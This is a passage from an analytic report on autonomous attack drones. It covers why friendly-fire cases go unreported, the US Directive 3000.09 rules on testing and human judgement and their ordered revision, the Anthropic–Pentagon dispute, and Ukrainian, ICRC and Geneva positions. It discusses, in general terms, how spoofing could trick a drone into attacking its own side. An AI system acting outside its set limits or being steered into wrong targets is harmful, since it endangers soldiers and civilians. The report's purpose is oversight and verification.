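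Such drones normally fly a programmed route to a fixed target that people chose before launch. None of these official statements suggests that one looked for a target in the country where it fell. In the terms used here, they were out of control but did not act as autonomous weapons. Adding target-recognition software to long-range drones could change what happens when they stray. A drone that searches for fuel tanks and strays 100 kilometres might find some in Estonia and attack them, while one with fixed coordinates would crash or hit whatever happened to be at the wrong place.

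### No confirmed case of a drone killing its own side

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a fully autonomous drone killing a member of its own side. Ukrainian soldiers have worried about this for years. The Star's *The age of killer robots* (2024) reported their concern that malfunctioning autonomous drones could hit their own forces. At the time, those drones still needed a pilot to lock on to the target.

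Such accidents probably don't usually become public, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that none have happened. The 2024 test stayed secret for two years, until one man disclosed it to promote a change in the rules. An army has less reason to disclose a test that killed its own soldiers.

Where the wreckage falls also biases the evidence. Most physical evidence about Russian autonomous drones comes from Ukraine, which examines what lands on its territory and has an incentive to publish its findings. But a Russian drone that hits Russian soldiers usually leaves its wreckage behind Russian lines, where Ukrainian investigators cannot collect it. The public therefore learns less about friendly fire than about attacks on the enemy.

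Investigators learn most from drones that fail to explode. The two wrecks that Ukrainian officials showed to reporters were largely intact. A drone that works as designed destroys its computer along with the target, and investigators may be unable to tell from a few burnt fragments beside a dead soldier whose drone it was, let alone how it selected him. The launch crew can't help much either, because they don't know where the drone went. It has no antenna and so sends them no telemetry, the data on position and condition that most aircraft transmit.

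A rough calculation shows how little silence can prove. Suppose that soldiers recognise one in five such deaths as the work of their own autonomous drone, that their superiors record half of those, and that one in ten of the records becomes public. The chance that any one death becomes public is then

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 percent.

If 50 such deaths had occurred in separate incidents, there would still be a 60 percent chance that none became public. The absence of a public case would become surprising, at the usual 95 percent level, only after about 300 deaths. The three fractions are invented, and the real ones could easily be several times higher or lower. But the less likely each death is to become public, the more deaths could occur without a public case, so judging armies by their public cases would make the most secretive one look safest.

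The lack of reported accidents is still some evidence that they have not happened. Fully autonomous attacks were probably rare until recently, so there may have been few opportunities for such an accident. An accident that killed dozens of soldiers would also be hard to hide in a war where nearly everyone carries a phone, and the press has reported Russian units shooting down their own drones. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence against an accident of that size than against a few that each killed one soldier.

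An army could learn more without putting a radio on the drone. For each launch, the crew could record the time, place, planned search area, software version and maximum flight time. Medical and casualty reports already record roughly when and where a soldier was hit. Someone comparing the two could at least ask whether a drone launched ten minutes earlier had caused a death within its reach. Most matches would be cases of enemy fire, and in a busy sector there might be dozens a day. An army could begin with those in which the soldier was on the friendly side of the drone's planned search area and no one had reported an enemy drone nearby.

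## What governments, militaries and developers require

Armies publish little about accidents with autonomous drones, so the debate relies heavily on official rules and expert opinions. These show what governments, officers and companies consider dangerous or acceptable, but not how often drones fail.

### What the 2023 US directive demands

The U.S. Department of Defense sets out its main rules on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last revised publicly in January 2023. The directive covers only armed systems, so it probably did not apply to the drone boat that capsized its towboat in 2025. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides manually by wire, which may include drones piloted over a fibre-optic cable.

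Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour. After a software change, they must check that the critical safety features still work, using simulation and automated tools where feasible. Once a weapon is in service, its owners must watch for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could cause failures. For example, if a drone's detector was trained only on summer pictures, they should test it again when it first snows.

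The U.S. Department of Defense directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, along with human error and coding mistakes. A developer therefore can't say that a drone worked properly if jamming made it attack the wrong truck. But under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never attacking. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, so two officials could reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

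A weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intends. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. A drone without a link to its operator can only break off.

Even a reliable time limit protects friendly troops only if the commander knows where they will be until it expires. Soldiers walking at 1.5 metres per second cover 900 metres during a ten-minute flight. If their last reported position is already 20 minutes old at launch, they could be 2.7 kilometres from it when the flight ends. The commander would have to order them to stay out of the search area, or launch only after a fresh report.

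The requirements for stopping an attack are strictest for supervised weapons. Their design must let an operator intervene, even after a failure, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". For a drone that nobody can supervise, the relevant text is one of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. It is unclear whether onboard software alone could satisfy this principle. A program that disarms the warhead when two position estimates disagree would catch some unintended behaviour, but not a case where the software classifies a friendly truck as a target with high confidence. A person with a working link might still stop that attack.

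Designers must also protect weapons against tampering and hacking, and make any AI in them resilient to spoofing and other deception. How much protection a weapon needs depends on the harm that interference could cause, so a drone with a small charge and a two-minute timer may need less than one that can search for hours.

### Why it does not require a human decision before each attack

The 2023 US directive has no general requirement that a person approve every lethal attack, though many people believe that US policy requires this. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), for example, suggests that a revised directive might retain "human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems". The 2023 directive explains how officials can approve fully autonomous weapons.

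Michael Horowitz, whose office helped revise the directive, said at its release that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The Congressional Research Service also says that, contrary to some news reports, US policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons.

The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this refers to broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not mean manual control. A US government paper from 2018 calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and situations. For a fully autonomous drone, the commander could exercise this judgement before launch by choosing the search area, the kinds of target and the time limit. These choices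 can't account for a friendly truck that drives into the area five minutes after launch.

Most autonomous weapons must be approved twice, once before formal development and once before fielding. Three senior officials have to agree each time. Weapons that can switch between autonomous and semi-autonomous modes are covered too, so a developer who adds a search mode to a piloted drone can't avoid the requirement by promising that crews will leave the mode off.

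A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. This rule is hard to apply to drone software that changes every week, because fifty small updates could together change what a drone attacks, even though none would look substantial by itself.

Some supervised weapons are exempt from this senior review, including those that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify, even though Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The testing requirements still apply to exempt weapons.

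The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's section on testing. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the U.S. defense act for 2026, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about such waivers. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress must also receive an annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

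Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through the review or would in future, so the public can't tell whether the review has stopped dangerous designs, approved everything or hardly ever taken place.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. These orders are part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a broader policy on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

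Its definitions of reliability, robustness and controllability would be demanding if the Pentagon applied them strictly to drones. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness includes maintaining a level of performance outside the intended conditions, so a drone designed for open fields would also have to behave acceptably over a burning town. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has no communications link, so it could count as controllable only if its own software can take the corrective action or if a commander's choices before launch are enough.

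The White House also wants to prevent companies from disabling, degrading or materially changing an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A drone manufacturer could not then quietly send out an update that changed which vehicles the drone attacks, or include a secret remote switch, even one meant as a safety measure. The drone's own crew could still have an override, but jamming could block it.

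As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no revised directive appears to be public, so it is unclear which safeguards the Pentagon has changed, if any. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the revision without publishing it. By law, the defence committees in Congress must receive notice of any change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days, so they may know more than the public.

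In July, Just Security argued that the Pentagon should update its definitions without overhauling them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a larger change, in which software that combines sensor data and selects targets would count as a weapon system in its own right. Such software might direct dozens of drones, so one wrong entry for a friendly convoy could affect them all, and testing only the drones would miss the error.

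The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January and have the command begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its stated mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces rapidly. A single command could make it easier to enforce common tests, but its leaders will be under pressure to deliver drones quickly.

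A Senate committee has proposed stricter wording than the 2023 directive. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft defence bill, completed on 10 June. Under the bill, autonomous weapons would have to allow human supervision and intervention, switch to manual control as a fail-safe, and send their controllers adequate monitoring data. Read literally, these rules would exclude a drone designed to fly without any link. But the committee also endorsed lethal autonomous weapons in general and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it may not have intended to exclude such drones.

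### When an enemy wants the accident to happen

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He warned that weakening the safeguards or rushing the reviews could lead to friendly fire against American or allied troops, and to civilian deaths in countries that host American forces. His first question was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and software that only recommends targets.

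He also suggested that an adversary might cause such an accident on purpose. American forces depend on other countries for bases and for permission to fly through their airspace. If an American drone killed people in one of these countries, its government might restrict or withdraw that access. An enemy could therefore do far more damage by tricking the drone into attacking than by shooting it down.

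Gallego cites no case in which this has happened. He asks whether the Pentagon has assessed the danger and whether it briefs allies when autonomous weapons enter their territory. Officials blamed Russian interference for pushing off course the Ukrainian drones that came down in Estonia and Finland, which makes part of the argument plausible. But no evidence shows that Russia meant them to land there.

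If Gallego is right about the motive, the average failure rate matters less than the worst failure an enemy can cause. In addition to counting failures in ordinary flights, testers would need a team that plays the enemy and tries to make the drone attack its own side.

Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. No Pentagon reply appears to be public, though officials may have answered him privately. DefenseScoop's report on the letter, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, says the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive.

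### Why Anthropic refused, and how the Pentagon answered

In early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, for "full, unrestricted access" to them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anthropic was willing to adapt its usage policies but refused to allow the models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

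The company's objection to autonomous weapons was based on the current state of the technology, which could change. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

The Pentagon held that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its restrictions, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, a step the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented and coercive. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, arguing that it was retaliation.

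Amodei's main claim was about whether the models are reliable, while the Pentagon's was about who has the right to decide how to use them. A general could agree that a model is not ready to choose targets and still object to a supplier making that decision for the army, so the Pentagon's insistence on unrestricted access doesn't show that it considers the models reliable enough for this use.

A developer's opinion of its own models deserves some weight, because its staff see many of the models' failures. But Amodei gave no failure rate for a weapon. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model in an autonomous weapon system, so there may be little direct evidence of how these models perform in one. His statement also concerned large general models, which most of today's small attack drones can't carry, so it is weak evidence about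 the compact detectors that these drones use.

### The military case for autonomy

The main military argument for autonomous weapons is that they can work where jamming has cut the link to their operators. The Congressional Research Service mentions this advantage and reports that US officials have said they may be compelled to develop such weapons if competitors do. In a 2018 paper, the US government argued that automated target selection can make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. That is possible, but it depends on how the software performs where an army uses it, and high accuracy on enemy tanks would not by itself protect friendly ones.

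Autonomy can also keep drone crews out of danger. A pilot usually has to stay within radio range, and the enemy can trace the radio signals. A crew that only launches the drone can leave immediately. Suppose, for illustration, that a crew member dies in 5 of every 10,000 piloted flights, but in only 1 of every 10,000 flights where the crew launches the drone and leaves. Autonomy would then save four crew members per 10,000 flights. It would reduce the army's own deaths overall as long as the drones killed fewer than four additional friendly soldiers over those flights. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below this limit would take about 7,500 flights without such a death.

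This comparison leaves out the soldiers a drone saves by destroying an enemy gun, and saving them could justify a higher risk. It also leaves out who bears that risk. The drone's crew becomes safer, while infantry near the target face more danger and may not know that anyone has launched an autonomous drone.

The need for speed is most convincing as a reason to let weapons fire without human approval when they are defending against a massed attack. If 20 drones approach a base at 50 metres per second and the crew detects them 2 kilometres away, the first will arrive in 40 seconds. An operator who needs five seconds to check each one can approve only eight in that time. The US directive exempts supervised weapons from senior review for this kind of situation. Speed is a weaker reason to let a drone attack a parked truck without approval, since a person may have time to check the truck before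 it moves.

An army may also adopt autonomy because it fears that its opponent will. The White House says that competitors are using military AI with little regard for human oversight. If both sides reason this way, each may field drones before it has finished testing them. Delay is more dangerous when the opponent has faster drones, but the army's own drones remain just as likely to attack friendly troops.

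### What Ukraine forbids

Ukraine's defence ministry currently prohibits fully autonomous operation, even though the country has some of the strongest military reasons to want autonomy. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, a person must verify the target in the final stages of an attack, but Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Without agreed definitions, people can disagree about, for example, whether a pilot who approved a truck from a kilometre away has verified the target that the drone hits.

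The rule that a pilot must verify the target is hardest to follow where autonomy is most useful. A pilot who has to verify the target during the final approach needs a fibre-optic cable or a radio that still works. If the rule allows the pilot to verify the target earlier, the drone can finish the attack alone, but its tracker might switch to another vehicle on the way. It is unclear whether the ministry treats the reported tests of target-selecting software in Crimea as exceptions.

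Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. The experiments on automation bias partly support his claim, but the West Point cadets usually resisted wrong advice, so human approval can still prevent some mistakes when people have enough time and training. Hoskins also expects countries facing an existential threat to use whatever means they have, which suggests that a ban may not hold in a military crisis.

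### The Red Cross and the Geneva talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding international rules on autonomous weapons. In 2021, it called for a ban on those that target people and on unpredictable ones, meaning weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For the rest, it called for limits on targets, duration, area and scale of use. Its main concern is protecting civilians and others covered by the laws of war, but unpredictable weapons also endanger the forces that use them.

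How much of a drone's behaviour must be predictable is open to argument. Nobody can say in advance which truck an object detector will pick out, but a timer can put a firm limit on how far the drone can fly before it disarms. A supporter of autonomy could argue that this limit makes the drone predictable enough if the area contains only enemy forces. A critic could reply that soldiers and civilians move, so the crew cannot know who will be in the area ten minutes later.

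The November 2026 conference in Geneva left open whether the instrument that experts are to draft by 2028 will be binding. According to Jurist, the ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a treaty and repeated its call for "meaningful human control". The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Until at least 2028, these talks will probably produce no binding rules on how reliable a fully autonomous drone must be or whether someone must be able to stop it.

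### Who could check a jammed drone

Some of these requirements are much easier to check than others. The table covers the case where jamming has cut both the command link and satellite navigation.

| Demand | Can the drone meet it under jamming? | Who could check it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after a set time | Yes, with an onboard timer | Crew reads the setting; testers examine the circuit |
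| Stay within a set area | Only if its position estimate is accurate | Range testers compare its route with an independent record |
| Obey an operator's order to stop | No | Range testers send the order under jamming |
| Resist jamming and spoofing | Partly | Testers who play the enemy, but only for the methods they try |
| Reflect appropriate human judgement | Yes, if this means decisions before launch | Commanders or reviewers read the orders and the limits set |
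| Be reliable near friendly troops | Unknown without enough relevant trials | An independent test office with the full results |
| Keep records of how it chose a target | Yes, but an explosion may destroy them | Investigators, if the memory survives |

A launch crew can check the drone's settings but cannot judge its detector. Judging the detector requires a test office with its own data, friendly vehicles to test against and the authority to reject a weapon. The US military has such an office, and the Senate committee's draft would make it responsible for confirming that autonomous weapons work against a realistic enemy. The office would have more drones to examine, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

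The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they happen more often than deaths and the people involved survive to describe them. But a drone without a communications link cannot report that it almost attacked a friendly truck, so the record would probably miss many such cases.

Sometimes the enemy is in the best position to examine a drone. Ukrainian officials could see that the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia had no antennas and read a list of target types from one drone's computer. An army cannot rely on its opponent to report faults honestly, but it can examine its own failed drones in the same way.

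Inspectors under a future treaty would have difficulty verifying a drone's software, because its crew could load a version with a longer target list hours after an inspection. A manufacturer could make such changes harder by building the drone to accept only software with an approved digital signature, which the drone can check without a radio link. But the inspectors would then have to trust whoever controls the signing keys, probably the army they were inspecting.
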